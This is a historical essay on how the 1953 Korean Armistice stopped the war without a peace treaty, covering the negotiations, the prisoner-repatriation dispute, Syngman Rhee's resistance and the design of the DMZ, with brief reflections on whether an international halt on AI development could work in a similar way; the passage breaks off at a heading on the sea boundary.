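# The Korean armistice: how a war was stopped without a peace treaty, and whether AI risk could be held the same way

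## The war, the armistice and the missing peace treaty

The Korean Armistice Agreement stopped the Korean War on 27 July 1953, after three years of fighting, close to the line where the war began. The generals who signed it meant it to hold until governments made peace, but governments never have. North and South Korea still face each other across a fortified strip of land. They have clashed many times since 1953, sometimes fatally, but neither has started a second full-scale war.

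### The war of 1950 to 1953

Japan ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 until its defeat in 1945. The United States then occupied the peninsula south of the 38th parallel, and the Soviet Union occupied the north. In 1948 the two halves became separate states: the Republic of Korea in the south, led by President Syngman Rhee and backed by the United States, and the Democratic People's Republic of Korea in the north, led by Kim Il Sung and backed by the Soviet Union. According to The Diplomat (2023), each leader wanted to unify Korea under his own government.

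That dispute was older than the war. On 25 June 1950 the North's Korean People's Army crossed the parallel to settle it by force. On the first day of fighting, Rhee told the American ambassador, John Muccio, that this might be the best chance to solve the Korean problem for good.

Other countries quickly joined the war. The UN Security Council backed military action against the attack, and the United States led that action through the United Nations Command (UNC). Sixteen countries sent armed forces, among them Britain, Turkey, Ethiopia and Colombia, and five more, including India and Sweden, sent hospital units. China entered the war on the northern side in the autumn of 1950, with an army it called the Chinese People's Volunteers.

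In the first year the front moved almost the whole length of the peninsula. The northern army took Seoul within days and by August had pushed the defenders into a corner around the port of Pusan, in the far south-east. In September American troops landed at Inchon, near Seoul and well behind the northern lines, and the northern army collapsed. The UN forces then crossed the 38th parallel and by November were close to the Yalu, the river that forms the border with China. The Chinese army attacked in large numbers and drove them back past Seoul, which changed hands for the third time in January 1951.

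After that, the front moved back and forth over shorter distances. The United States government, reporting to the Security Council as the Unified Command (1953), wrote that the UN forces regained the initiative early in 1951, reached a line across central Korea by March, and by June held positions generally north of the 38th parallel. Truce talks opened in July 1951. Neither side tried a sustained offensive after that, but the fighting went on for two more years while the delegates bargained, and many people died for little ground. On the night of 13 July 1953, two weeks before the armistice was signed, the Chinese and North Korean armies launched their heaviest attack in over two years and moved the front a short distance.

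Nobody has a firm count of the dead. The Unified Command reported casualties (killed, wounded and missing combined) of more than 300,000 for the South Korean forces, about 141,000 for the American, and about 14,000 for the other fifteen contingents. It put the enemy's casualties at between 1.5 and 2 million, but this was a guess about an opponent, made within days of the signing. It said the number of civilians killed or hurt was impossible to estimate. Totals commonly given today for all the dead, soldiers and civilians, run from about two million to more than three million, and much of that spread comes from the uncounted civilians.

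### Ceasefire, armistice, treaty, settlement

The differences between several words for the end of a war matter a good deal in Korea, though people use them interchangeably.

A ceasefire is an order or agreement to stop shooting. It can last an afternoon and needs no other terms. An armistice is an agreement between military commanders to stop fighting, but it does not settle what the war was about. It usually includes terms meant to keep the fighting from resuming, such as where each army may stand and what happens when someone breaks the rules. A peace treaty is an agreement between states that legally ends the war. A political settlement is an agreement on the disputed question, which in this case is who governs Korea and on what terms the two states live side by side.

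The ceasefire is in paragraph 12 of the Korean armistice, where the commanders agreed to halt all hostilities twelve hours after the signing. Most of the other 62 paragraphs concern how to maintain it. They fix a Military Demarcation Line (MDL) along the front and a Demilitarized Zone (DMZ) extending two kilometres on each side, forbid reinforcements, and regulate the return of prisoners. They also create two supervisory bodies: a Military Armistice Commission (MAC) of officers from both sides, to settle violations by negotiation, and a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) from four countries, to inspect what came into Korea.

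A treaty and a settlement often arrive together, but either can exist without the other. Two governments could end a state of war by treaty while each still claimed the whole country, or they could live for decades on terms both tolerate without signing anything. Korean diplomacy now also includes the end-of-war declaration, a political statement that the war is over, which is weaker than a peace treaty. Koh (2026), in *Can Korea finally turn its armistice into lasting peace?*, describes it as an interim measure that emerged when a treaty proved hard to get. He cites a former South Korean foreign minister, Song Min-soon, who recalled that from 2006 people used "peace treaty", "security agreement" and "end-of-war declaration" without clearly distinguishing them.

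### An agreement written to be replaced

*The Korean War Armistice Agreement* (1953) was meant to be temporary. In the first sentence of its preamble, the commanders gave their aim as a complete end to hostilities "until a final peaceful settlement is achieved". They also described the terms as "purely military in character", so the agreement did not address who should govern Korea.

In paragraph 60 of the armistice, the commanders recommended that the governments on both sides hold a political conference within three months to negotiate the departure of foreign troops and "the peaceful settlement of the Korean question, etc." They could only recommend this, because generals could not commit their governments to negotiate, let alone to accept a particular result. The conference met in Geneva in April 1954, about six months late, and failed to produce a settlement.

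The armistice survived that failure because paragraph 62 keeps its terms in effect until the two sides "expressly" supersede them, either by amendment or by an agreement for a peaceful settlement at the political level. Paragraph 61 requires the commanders of both sides to agree to any amendment. The drafters set a target date for the conference but no expiry date for the armistice, and they included no procedure for one side to withdraw by giving notice.

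According to the United States Institute of Peace's overview *70 Years After the Armistice, the Korean Peninsula Still Struggles for Peace* (2023), North Korea has several times declared the armistice invalid, while the other parties and the international community have regarded it as valid until a peace treaty replaces it. Paragraph 62 supports their position well, but it can settle at most whether the agreement is still in force, not whether an army stays on its own side of the line.

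Eleven days after the signing, the Unified Command told the Security Council that the armistice was meant to make a final settlement possible and rested on the assumption that both sides would pursue one in good faith. In the same report, it complained at length about the other side's bad faith in the talks, so it seems unlikely that the Command expected a quick peace.

### Who signed, and who did not

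The delegates, Lieutenant General William Harrison for the UN Command and General Nam Il for both the North Korean and Chinese forces, signed the armistice first, at ten in the morning at Panmunjom, a village on the front. The commanders signed afterwards: Mark Clark for the UN Command, Kim Il Sung for the Korean People's Army and Peng Dehuai for the Chinese People's Volunteers.

All five signed as soldiers. Kim was also head of his government, but he signed as Supreme Commander. Clark was an American general acting for the United Nations, and Peng led an army that Beijing officially treated as volunteers. No state was itself a party to the agreement. This fits an agreement that its drafters called purely military, and it meant that none of the governments had made peace with any other.

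South Korea did not sign the armistice. Rhee had opposed the talks from the start and refused to sign because a halt near the 38th parallel meant giving up the unified country he was fighting for. His army had taken about two thirds of the casualties on its side, according to the Unified Command's figures. The armistice still covered his army because the commanders' orders applied to all forces under their control, and Rhee had placed his troops under the UN Command in July 1950.

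According to The Diplomat, South Korea's role in how the fighting stopped is part of the reason there is no peace treaty. South Korea had not signed the armistice, which left doubt about who should make peace with whom. Koh lists formulas that governments have proposed since the 1960s, including a treaty between the two Koreas, a treaty between North Korea and the United States, and three-party and four-party talks. South Korea eventually accepted the armistice in writing in the 1991 Basic Agreement, in which, USIP notes, the two Koreas promised to abide by it until they had turned it into "a solid state of peace".

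### Four concepts, and the question about AI

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. The Unified Command relied on it openly. It told the Security Council that the best assurance against a new attack was the enemy's knowledge that the UN forces would respond at once, and for that reason it had given up some of the safeguards it wanted in the armistice, such as a limit on building military airfields in the North.

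A commitment problem is the difficulty of making a deal when neither side can be sure the other will keep it once conditions change. Suppose the United States withdrew its troops from South Korea in return for a North Korean promise of peace. Once the troops had gone, the South would have little means of enforcing that promise. The North could have the same worry about giving up its weapons. Both sides may then keep to an armed truce, even though each would prefer a settlement it could trust.

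An end state is the lasting condition a strategy aims to reach. A theory of victory explains which end state counts as success and how one's actions would bring it about. Rhee and Kim each had a clear theory of victory, which was to unify Korea by force. The UN Command's military aim was narrower, to repel the attack and restore peace in the area, and by July 1953 it could claim to have come close. Yet on the day the armistice was signed, the sixteen governments with forces in Korea declared that they still sought a "united, independent and democratic Korea". The peninsula has instead remained divided and heavily armed for more than seventy years, an outcome that none of the warring parties had named as its goal.

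People who worry about advanced AI have a similar difficulty defining success. They can fairly easily list what they want to prevent, such as AI systems that escape human control or weapons that such systems help to build, but it is much harder to describe the condition in which the danger would count as dealt with. One candidate is an AI halt, in which governments would agree to stop AI development beyond some limit without agreeing on how or whether to go further, much as the generals at Panmunjom stopped the shooting without agreeing on who should rule Korea.

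Like the armistice, a halt on AI would need a line that both sides can recognise, a way to check that nobody has crossed it, a reason not to cross it, and a place to take complaints. It might well begin as a stopgap and still be in force two generations later, and Korea offers a long record of how such an arrangement ages. There are also large differences. An infantry division is easier to see than a computation in a data centre, and a side that is invaded can still fight back, which might not be possible after a breach of an AI halt.

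### Timeline, 1953 to 2026

- **27 July 1953:** The commanders sign the armistice, and the fighting stops at 22:00.
- **April to June 1954:** The Geneva conference discusses Korea and ends without an agreement on it.
- **21 June 1957:** The UN Command tells the North Korean side that it no longer considers itself bound by the ban on new weapons.
- **December 1991:** The two Koreas sign the Basic Agreement.
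- **1994:** North Korea, in April, and China, in September, withdraw from the Military Armistice Commission.
- **October 2006:** North Korea tests a nuclear weapon for the first time.
- **2010:** The South Korean warship *Cheonan* sinks in March; South Korea blames a North Korean attack, which the North denies. In November North Korean artillery shells the island of Yeonpyeong.
- **2018 to 2019:** Kim Jong Un meets the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, at Panmunjom and the US president, Donald Trump, in Singapore; a second summit with Trump, in Hanoi in February 2019, ends without agreement.
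- **Late 2023:** Kim Jong Un declares the two Koreas to be two hostile states.
- **23 March 2026:** North Korea's parliament amends the constitution and removes the goal of reunification; the state publishes the text in November, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* (2026).
- **15 August 2026:** The South Korean president, Lee Jae Myung, proposes talks on ending the war, according to The Korea Times' *Lee reaffirms commitment to replacing Korean armistice with peace regime* (2026).
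- **September to November 2026:** Mines in the DMZ wound three South Korean soldiers on 21 September, and the UN Command finds a violation of the armistice, according to VOA's *Why a mine blast in Demilitarized Zone fuels tensions between the Koreas*; North Korea denies responsibility. Its troops cross the MDL about 40 times in October and November, according to The Korea Times' *North Korean troops cross inter-Korean border about 40 times* (2026).

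## Agreeing to stop, 1951 to 1953

The delegates first met on 10 July 1951 at Kaesong, a town just south of the 38th parallel, and their commanders signed the armistice on 27 July 1953. They had agreed on most of its terms by the spring of 1952, but the war went on for another fifteen months because the two sides could not agree on what to do with prisoners who refused to go home. In the final weeks, the president of South Korea, which was fighting on the UN Command's side, nearly wrecked the agreement.

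Walter Hermes's *Truce Tent and Fighting Front*, the US Army's official history, is the fullest American account of the bargaining. The Army published it partly to teach officers who might have to negotiate with Communists. Hermes worked mainly from American files, so he often had to guess at the other side's motives.

### How the delegates chose to bargain

Both sides kept fighting while they negotiated. The UN Command wanted this because an early truce would have let the Chinese army rest and dig in during the talks. Admiral C. Turner Joy, who led the Command's delegation until May 1952, also believed that firmness moved the communist side only when military force backed it. But in March 1952, when General Matthew Ridgway, then the UN commander, wanted to tell the other side that refusing his next offer would end the talks, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services)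 forbade anything that sounded like an ultimatum, according to Korean War Online's *The Package Proposal*, a chapter of Hermes's book. The United States and its allies did not want to do the extra fighting that would have to follow a refusal, so the threat would have been empty.

The armies therefore lost a great many men but did not fight hard enough to change the terms. In *The Hijacked War*, a history of the Chinese prisoners, Chang writes that 12,300 Americans and at least 90,000 Chinese soldiers died in the last two years of the war, and that American bombing killed at least 140,000 North Korean civilians. About 45 per cent of American casualties in the war came in those two years.

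The delegates also kept politics off the agenda as far as they could. The communist side wanted to discuss the withdrawal of foreign troops. The UN Command called that a matter for governments, and in July 1951 the two sides settled on a vague final agenda item, "recommendations" to the governments concerned. This item proved the easiest to settle. Nam Il proposed a text on 6 February 1952, and eleven days later the Command accepted his revised version word for word. Joy told Ridgway that people could interpret it in almost any way they liked. American officials saw this as an advantage because they did not expect a good political settlement soon and thought that making fewer promises now would make it easier to reach a workable arrangement without one. The generals probably could not have stopped the war on any other basis, but it meant that no government had promised anything about the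 question that started it.

The communist delegates first wanted both armies to return to the 38th parallel. The UN Command, which held ground north of it along most of the front, insisted on the line where the armies stood. On 27 November 1951 the delegates agreed to use that line if they settled everything else within thirty days. If they took longer, they would redraw it before signing. This settled the territorial question for the time being, and officials in Washington hoped it would show whether the other side really wanted an armistice. Ridgway and Joy had argued against fixing the line early because they thought the communist armies would have no reason to hurry once their ground was secure.

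They turned out to be largely right. The thirty days ran out on 27 December with no real change in the talks or on the battlefield, and the front then hardly moved for a year and a half. In April 1953 General Mark Clark, Ridgway's successor, reported that the armies' positions differed from the 1951 line in only thirteen places, by two and a half kilometres at most, according to *The Communists Come to Terms*, a later chapter of Hermes's history on Korean War Online.

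Because the line would be redrawn to follow the front as it stood at the end, each army had a reason to attack just before the signing. The communist side attacked on the night of 10 June 1953, as staff officers were about to start revising the line, and again in July. Colonel Murray, an American officer at the talks, complained that every attack would provoke a counter-attack and that the line might never be settled.

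### The prisoners

Article 118 of the 1949 Geneva Convention requires captors to send prisoners home without delay once the fighting ends. The delegates who wrote it remembered that the Soviet Union had kept German and Japanese prisoners as labour for years after 1945, and they wanted to prevent a repeat. They made no provision for a prisoner who did not want to go home.

There were many such prisoners in Korea. According to Korean War Online's *Prisoners of War*, another chapter by Hermes, the North Korean army had taken thousands of captured South Koreans into its ranks, and many Chinese soldiers had earlier served Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists, who had lost the Chinese civil war and now governed Taiwan. A few days before the talks opened, General Robert McClure, the US Army's chief of psychological warfare, warned that China might punish or execute the former Nationalists for surrendering.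 He suggested sending them to Taiwan, which the United States still regarded as part of China. He also thought enemy soldiers would surrender more readily if they knew nobody would force them to go back.

American officials wavered for months. Ridgway saw merit in letting prisoners choose whether to go home, but he warned that it broke the Geneva Convention and set a precedent that could hurt the United States in later wars. The Joint Chiefs adopted the idea for planning in the summer of 1951 and dropped it in October, because recovering their own prisoners mattered more. They were still undecided when the talks on prisoners began on 11 December.

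A week later the two sides exchanged lists of prisoners. The communist side named 11,559, although it had claimed over 65,000 in its own news reports. The UN Command held about 132,000, and had reclassified another 37,000, mostly South Koreans, as civilian internees. Admiral Ruthven Libby, the American delegate on this item, objected that exchanging all prisoners would give the communist armies the equivalent of ten divisions.

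On 2 January 1952 Libby proposed that each prisoner should decide for himself whether to go home, pointing out that the communist side claimed to have let captured South Koreans choose between joining the northern army and being released at the front. His counterpart, General Lee Sang Cho, called the plan a slave trade and appealed to the Geneva Convention, "with considerable justice", as Hermes concedes. The State Department replied that the Convention existed to protect individuals, so letting them choose did not violate its spirit. Joy thought his government was on unsound ground, and that most enemy soldiers surrendered because they were hungry or out of ammunition, regardless of what they were promised. At the end of February President Truman decided that the United States would not return prisoners who would violently resist going back.

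Nobody knew how many prisoners would resist repatriation. The UN Command's chief of staff guessed about 16,000 of the 132,000 military prisoners, and at the start of April an American staff officer told the communist side that it could expect about 116,000 back. The communist side found this acceptable enough to agree, in effect, to a count, and it issued an amnesty declaration for the Command to publicise in the camps.

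The Command began interviewing prisoners on 8 April. To keep fellow prisoners from influencing the result, it had each man bring his belongings so that he would not have to return to his old compound. The interviewer told him of the amnesty, warned him of what might happen to his family if he refused to go home, and asked him up to seven questions. Anyone who said that he would fight or kill himself rather than go home went to a separate compound. Seven compounds, holding over 37,000 committed North Korean Communists, refused to take part, and the Command counted these prisoners as willing to go home.

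The result astonished the Command as well. Only about 70,000 of more than 170,000 prisoners and internees would return without force. The estimate had been 116,000, and the shortfall was larger than those totals suggest, because the 70,000 included 7,200 civilian internees whom the estimate had not covered. When Colonel Tsai Cheng-wen, a Chinese staff officer, heard the figure on 19 April, he was at first unable to speak. He came back the next day convinced that the Americans had tricked him. The communist side refused any further screening, even by the neutral or Red Cross teams that the Command offered.

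The prisoners' choices may not have been fully free. According to Hermes, the chief of staff had noted before the screening that more than half of the Chinese prisoners were well organised under strong leaders with Nationalist sympathies. According to Chang, Chiang Kai-shek's son, Chiang Ching-kuo, had organised the whole effort to win prisoners over since early 1951. Communists ran other compounds, and Korean War Online's *Koje-do*, named after the island with the largest camps, describes riots and violence in them as common well before they drew international attention. The interviews gave a man some protection from the leaders of his compound, but only after he had lived under them for months. The screening figures therefore partly reflected who controlled each compound.

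On 28 April 1952 Joy offered to drop the UN Command's demand for limits on airfields if the communist side gave up its nomination of the Soviet Union as a "neutral" inspector and accepted the screening figures. This trade settled the first two issues, leaving the prisoners as the only obstacle. In May Truman publicly refused to secure an armistice by sending people back to "slaughter or slavery". The talks made no progress over the summer, and on 8 October General Harrison, who had replaced Joy, walked out. Korean War Online's *The Beginning of the End* records that he did not know whether he would return.

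The question of whether prisoners could refuse to return home held up the armistice for so long because neither government could easily give way on it. If thousands of captured Chinese soldiers chose Taiwan, that would support Chiang's claim to be China's rightful ruler. Truman had publicly committed himself to the American position on moral grounds. The mistaken estimate of how many prisoners would return made things worse, since the communist side could now treat any American figure as a trick. And because the front was stable, each side could endure another month of war.

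The solution was to hand the prisoners who refused to go home to a third party. In December 1952 the UN General Assembly adopted an Indian proposal for a commission of neutral states to take custody of them. When the talks resumed on 26 April 1953, the communist side offered something similar, but it wanted the prisoners sent to a neutral country for six months while its officers tried to persuade them to return. The UN Command wanted to keep them in Korea and limit the persuasion to sixty days. On 7 May the communist side gave up the move abroad and cut the period to four months. On 25 May the Command accepted ninety days and majority voting in the commission, and dropped its demand to free the Korean prisoners immediately.

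The two sides signed the prisoner terms on 8 June 1953. A Neutral Nations Repatriation Commission from Poland, Czechoslovakia, Sweden, Switzerland and India would take custody of the prisoners who refused to go home, and India would provide the chairman and all the troops. Each side could send officers to talk to its own men for ninety days. The political conference would then have thirty days to decide what to do with those who still refused, and after that they would become civilians. According to a United Nations document, the UN Command had insisted throughout that no prisoner should face indefinite captivity. The terms included no explicit right to refuse repatriation, and officials in Washington thought the Chinese had chosen the wording so they could accept that right without admitting it.

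Korean War Online's *Finale*, the last chapter of Hermes's history, reports that in August and September 1953 the UN Command sent more than 75,000 prisoners north and received more than 12,000. It handed the commission more than 22,000 who refused to go home, and the communist side handed over 359. Many prisoners would not listen to the communist officers, who used only ten of their ninety days for persuading them, and just over 600 changed their minds. According to Chang, 7,110 of some 21,000 Chinese prisoners went home and 14,342 went to Taiwan.

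Chang calculates that nearly one American soldier, more than six Chinese soldiers and ten North Korean civilians died in the last two years of the war for each Chinese prisoner who went to Taiwan. He admits that the comparison is imprecise. It overstates the deaths per prisoner because it counts the dead from July 1951, though the prisoners became the only obstacle to an armistice in April 1952, and because it leaves out the tens of thousands of Koreans who also avoided a forced return. Even so, the death toll was very high. Joy wrote in 1955 that the policy had put the welfare of former Communist soldiers above that of the Command's own men, both in the enemy's camps and at the front.

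### Why the communist side came to terms

In February 1953 Clark proposed an exchange of sick and wounded prisoners. On 28 March Kim Il Sung and Peng Dehuai accepted and suggested reopening the talks. Two days later the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, proposed handing prisoners who refused repatriation to a neutral state. The communist side had resisted that idea for more than a year, and historians disagree about why it changed its position.

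The timing suggests that Moscow drove the decision to end the war. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and on 19 March the new Soviet leaders approved letters asking Mao Zedong and Kim to end the war. Kathryn Weathersby, who translated many of the Soviet documents, argues in "Stalin, Mao, and the End of the Korean War" (1998) that Stalin had wanted the war to go on because it tied down American forces and did the Soviet Union little harm. In August 1952 he told Zhou that the North Koreans had lost nothing except casualties. Chen Jian, in *Mao's China and the Cold War* (2001), gives more weight to Beijing's own calculations and less to Stalin's death.

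Exhaustion helps to explain why the communist side was willing to accept a way out, but not why it took one in March 1953 rather than a year earlier. Both North Korea and China had been under strain for some time. American bombing had destroyed most North Korean towns, and Kim was ready to settle in the summer of 1952, but Mao and Stalin were not. China was about to begin its first five-year plan and needed the money. In 1972 Zhou told President Nixon that China had not wanted to prolong the war over prisoners. Chang calls this claim disingenuous and thinks the North Koreans would dispute it.

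Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, later credited a nuclear threat with bringing about the armistice. Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs that he had discreetly let the other side know that the United States would not hold back in its choice of weapons if the talks failed. The best-known message went through India. In New Delhi in late May 1953, Dulles told the prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that if the talks failed, the United States would probably step up its military effort and the war might widen. He does not seem to have mentioned atomic weapons, and Nehru later denied passing anything on.

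Two historians examined the claim in the same 1988 issue of *International Security*, and neither fully accepted it. Roger Dingman, in "Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War", found the American signals of 1953 too ambiguous to amount to a clear threat. Rosemary Foot, in "Nuclear Coercion and the Ending of the Korean Conflict", took the administration's interest in using atomic weapons more seriously but doubted that it decided the outcome. She pointed to other pressures on the communist side and to concessions by both sides.

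The order of events supports them. Zhou made his offer on 30 March, seven weeks before Dulles reached New Delhi, and on 7 May the communist side dropped its demand to move prisoners abroad. The American offer of 25 May contained four concessions, so the communist side had good reason to accept it on 4 June even without a threat. There is still a case that the threat produced this last step, since Clark had written to Kim and Peng on 27 May to urge acceptance and warn that he would not keep repeating himself, and the Joint Chiefs were ready to end the talks if the answer was no. At most, though, the threat probably hurried an agreement that both sides were already close to.

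Bargaining theory offers one way to explain why the war lasted so long. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) argues that because war destroys lives and wealth, there should always be some deal that both sides prefer to fighting. They can miss it because each side knows its own strength and has reason to bluff about it, because they face a commitment problem, or, more rarely, because they cannot divide what they are fighting over. In Korea, the first year of fighting showed both sides that neither could take the whole peninsula without losses it was unwilling to accept, and within five months of starting talks they had agreed on an armistice line. More fighting in 1952 could reveal little that would help settle the dispute over prisoners, which was about a principle and therefore hard to divide. The neutral commission resolved the dispute by giving China a chance to persuade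 its soldiers to return and guaranteeing the United States that nobody would force them.

Dan Reiter, in *How Wars End* (2009), gives more weight to commitment problems. He argues that states may fight on for total victory to avoid depending on an enemy's promises. This may explain the UN advance towards the Yalu in 1950. After China intervened, total victory was no longer worth what it would take, and the United States settled for a line it could defend. Elizabeth Stanley, in *Paths to Peace* (2009), adds that long wars often end after a change of leaders, because new leaders have less invested in the old position. Two such changes occurred within seven weeks in early 1953, when Eisenhower took office and Stalin died.

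No single cause fully explains the armistice, but Stalin's death fits the timing best. Of the leaders involved, he had the least to lose from more fighting, and his allies had strong reasons to stop when he died.

### Rhee tries to stop the armistice

The southern alliance also had a commitment problem. Rhee could not unify Korea without American troops, and he feared that the Americans would leave after the fighting stopped. In January 1950, months before the invasion, the US secretary of state had left South Korea off a list of places in Asia that the United States would fight to defend. An armistice would also weaken Rhee's bargaining power, since the Americans needed his cooperation most before they signed.

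In April 1953, as the talks were about to resume, crowds marched in Seoul and Pusan for unification or death. On 24 April Rhee's ambassador told Eisenhower that Rhee was preparing to withdraw his army from the UN Command if the armistice allowed Chinese troops to stay south of the Yalu. Clark flew to Seoul three days later and left thinking Rhee was bluffing. According to the chapter on Rhee at Korean War Online, Rhee asked Clark on 12 May whether the South Korean guards could free the Korean prisoners without involving him. Clark reminded him that the guards were under the UN Command, and Rhee dropped the subject.

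American commanders had already drawn up and shelved a plan to intervene in 1952, when Rhee was using illegal methods against his opponents in parliament, according to *Scope of the Coverage*, the State Department's introduction to its published documents on the war. On 4 May 1953 Maxwell Taylor, commander of the US Eighth Army, the main ground force in Korea, set out in *Outline Plan Everready* (Taylor, 1953) what his troops should do if the Command lost control of the South Korean army. The plan's stated purpose was to protect UN forces and supplies and uphold the UN position on the armistice.

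On 25 May Clark and the American ambassador told Rhee about the final offer on prisoners, presented at Panmunjom the same day. They promised him military and economic support if he cooperated, but no defence treaty, because a treaty would weaken the UN character of the war effort and might be hard to get through Congress. Rhee was shocked and refused to cooperate.

Four days later officials from the State Department met the Joint Chiefs to decide what to do about Rhee. According to the State Department's published record, the Army chief of staff, General J. Lawton Collins, said the real issue was whether Clark should have authority to declare martial law, take dissidents into custody, "which would probably include Rhee", and set up a military government. He also raised the alternative of promising Rhee a security pact. That night Collins (1953) authorised Clark to take preliminary measures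 while the government considered the problem. In a later message Collins ruled out a military government by the UN Command, but left Clark free to protect his forces if South Koreans themselves turned against Rhee's government.

Eddleman's (1953) *Memorandum for the Record* notes that the generals referred the question to the president. On 30 May Eisenhower approved offering a treaty. The State Department's later heading for its documents on these weeks describes a decision not to carry out Everready "in favor of" a security pact. The United States had seriously discussed overthrowing Rhee, its ally, but chose to seek his cooperation by offering the pact. It kept the plan ready, and on 8 June Clark (1953) sent his commanders revised instructions in case Rhee acted alone.

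Rhee acted ten days later. In the early hours of 18 June, South Korean guards let about 25,000 North Korean prisoners who refused to go home walk out of four camps. The breakouts continued after American troops took over as guards. Of about 35,400 such prisoners, only 8,600 were left at the end of the month, which explains the figure of 27,000 that Time magazine reported. Sixty-one prisoners died in the breakouts. CIA's *The Release of North Korean Prisoners of War* (1953), written on 18 June, noted that analysts had already listed a release among the things Rhee might do to block a truce. In May, Clark had warned Washington of a possible release and said he could do little to prevent it. Rhee told Clark that he had kept quiet to spare him embarrassment.

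According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the breakout, staff officers at Panmunjom had just agreed on every paragraph of the armistice. The communist side stopped work at once and accused the UN Command of helping Rhee. It asked whether the Command could control the South Korean army and whether the armistice covered South Korea. But it did not end the talks. CIA's *Latest Developments at Panmunjom* (1953) reported on 20 June that the communist side had asked only for a recess and that its letter raised the possibility of a truce without South Korea. This restraint is strong evidence that the communist side very much wanted an armistice by then.

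### What Washington paid for Rhee's consent

Eisenhower sent Walter Robertson, the State Department's senior official for the Far East, to Seoul, where he met Rhee almost daily for two weeks. Meanwhile Clark let the South Koreans think the UN forces might leave. He moved troops, slowed supplies and stopped the equipment for four new South Korean divisions. General Taylor told reporters he could pull the UN troops out of the line if Rhee fought on, and that the South Koreans would have to rebuild their army from the parts.

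Before Robertson left on 12 July, Rhee promised in writing not to obstruct the armistice. In return he obtained five pledges:

- a mutual defence treaty after the armistice;
- long-term economic aid, starting with 200 million dollars;
- the planned expansion of his army, to twenty divisions;
- an American promise to leave the political conference with him if it had achieved nothing after ninety days;
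- high-level talks with the United States before that conference.

He gave up his demands that Chinese troops leave and that Korea unite before any signing.

The communist side still wanted to know what would happen if Rhee broke his word. On 13 July Harrison told its delegates that if South Korean units attacked, the UN Command would keep to the armistice and give those units no supplies, even if the communist side struck back. This promise was probably a stronger guarantee than Rhee's letter, because his army could not fight for long without American ammunition and fuel.

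The sequence of events suggests that Rhee could not have won the treaty by quiet diplomacy, although Hermes thinks he could have won everything he got that way. American officials refused the treaty on 25 May and approved it five days later, after a meeting called to deal with Rhee's resistance. Releasing the prisoners did not win him the treaty, because by 17 June he had already been offered it and had turned it down, since the offer required him to accept the armistice. The release did give him a say in the fate of the prisoners and a good deal of prestige at home.

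Dulles and the South Korean foreign minister initialled the Mutual Defense Treaty in Seoul on 8 August 1953 and signed it in Washington on 1 October. Each country agreed to act, according to its own constitutional processes, against an armed attack on the other in the Pacific area. The US Senate added an understanding that this commitment covered only an external attack on territory that the United States recognised as lawfully under South Korean control. Clark had already told Rhee in June that the United States would never help South Korea if it started the fighting.

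That left the question of who would command the South Korean army, and the two governments argued about it for another year. *Inclusion of the Republic of Korea in the US Defense Perimeter* (Yungblud and Sadakov, 2021), a study of the talks of June to November 1954, found that conflict between the two allies had grown since the armistice. Officials in Washington were also still planning for a break with Rhee. A later version of Everready, which the State Department has published, listed possible measures against a defiant South Korea, including cutting off supplies, grounding its air force, bombing its ammunition dumps and detaining dissident leaders.

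The two governments settled the matter in an Agreed Minute on 17 November 1954, the day the treaty came into force. South Korea agreed to leave its forces under the operational control of the UN Command while the Command was responsible for the country's defense. In exchange, the United States promised up to 700 million dollars in military and economic aid for the coming year and support for a larger army. Rhee kept calling for a march north, but ordering one would now have broken the agreement under which the United States helped fund his army.

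## Drawing the line and the buffer zone

Soldiers at the front needed to know where to stop, whatever their governments had promised each other. The first eleven paragraphs of *The Korean War Armistice Agreement* cover this, before the order to cease fire. On land, the commanders drew a line and withdrew their troops from the ground on either side. They drew no line at sea, and the two Koreas have fought there several times since. The land line has held much better, but most of its markers have disappeared. Since 2024, North Korean soldiers building fences and minefields have repeatedly crossed onto what the South regards as its side.

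### From a pencil line to 1,292 markers

The MDL follows the front of July 1953 for about 248 kilometres across hills, valleys and marshes. Officers drew it by hand, in pencil, on a 1:50,000 map, according to a New York Times report of October 2026 relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. The same report gives the width of the pencil line as about 50 metres on the ground, or one millimetre on the map. The two sides put up 1,292 yellow markers, roughly one every 190 metres, to show soldiers where the line ran.

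Each army then had 72 hours to take its troops, supplies and equipment out of the DMZ. Paragraph 13(a) also required both sides to report the minefields and barbed wire they had left there, and to remove them within another 45 days under the supervision of the joint armistice commission (MAC).

Nobody, soldier or civilian, may cross the military demarcation line without permission from the Military Armistice Commission (MAC). Entering the demilitarised zone also requires the MAC's permission, except for people engaged in "civil administration and relief". Paragraph 10 of the armistice makes the UN commander responsible for that work south of the line and the North Korean and Chinese commanders responsible for it north of the line. Each side may have at most 1,000 people in the zone for this work at any one time. The MAC sets the number of civil police and the weapons they carry, and everyone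 else must go unarmed unless the MAC authorises otherwise. The MAC's observers and the neutral inspectors may move about freely.

These rules work as written only if both sides take part in the MAC, which also directs the marking of the line under paragraph 4. Since North Korea and China left the commission in 1994, no joint body has been able to authorise a crossing or order a missing marker replaced.

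### What the buffer does

The commanders wrote in paragraph 1 of the armistice that the DMZ was meant to prevent incidents that might lead to a resumption of hostilities. In her statistical study "Scraps of Paper?" (2003), Virginia Page Fortna counts demilitarized zones among the ceasefire terms that help peace last. She argues that such terms change incentives, reduce uncertainty about intentions and help to manage accidents. The Korean DMZ does all three to a small extent.

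Distance mainly helps prevent accidental clashes. In 1953 the trenches were only a few hundred metres apart in places, so a nervous sentry could start a firefight. The four-kilometre buffer zone put the two armies out of range of each other's rifles and most of their machine guns.

Empty ground also makes an advance easier to recognise. When two armies are in contact, an officer who sees movement opposite him cannot easily tell a patrol or a change of units from the start of an assault. If the ground between them is supposed to be empty, a battalion on it is a breach, and he can see it before it reaches his positions. This makes a surprise attack harder and therefore less attractive.

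The zone gives only a little warning time. Crossing its four kilometres on foot takes about an hour on level ground and longer in the mountains, but a tank on a good road could do it in under ten minutes. That may be enough time to man the defences, call headquarters and perhaps ask the other side what is happening. The zone does not protect against artillery, which can fire over it, and Seoul is only about 40 kilometres to the south. Preventing a deliberate attack therefore depends mostly on deterrence.

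### The sea, where nobody agreed on a line

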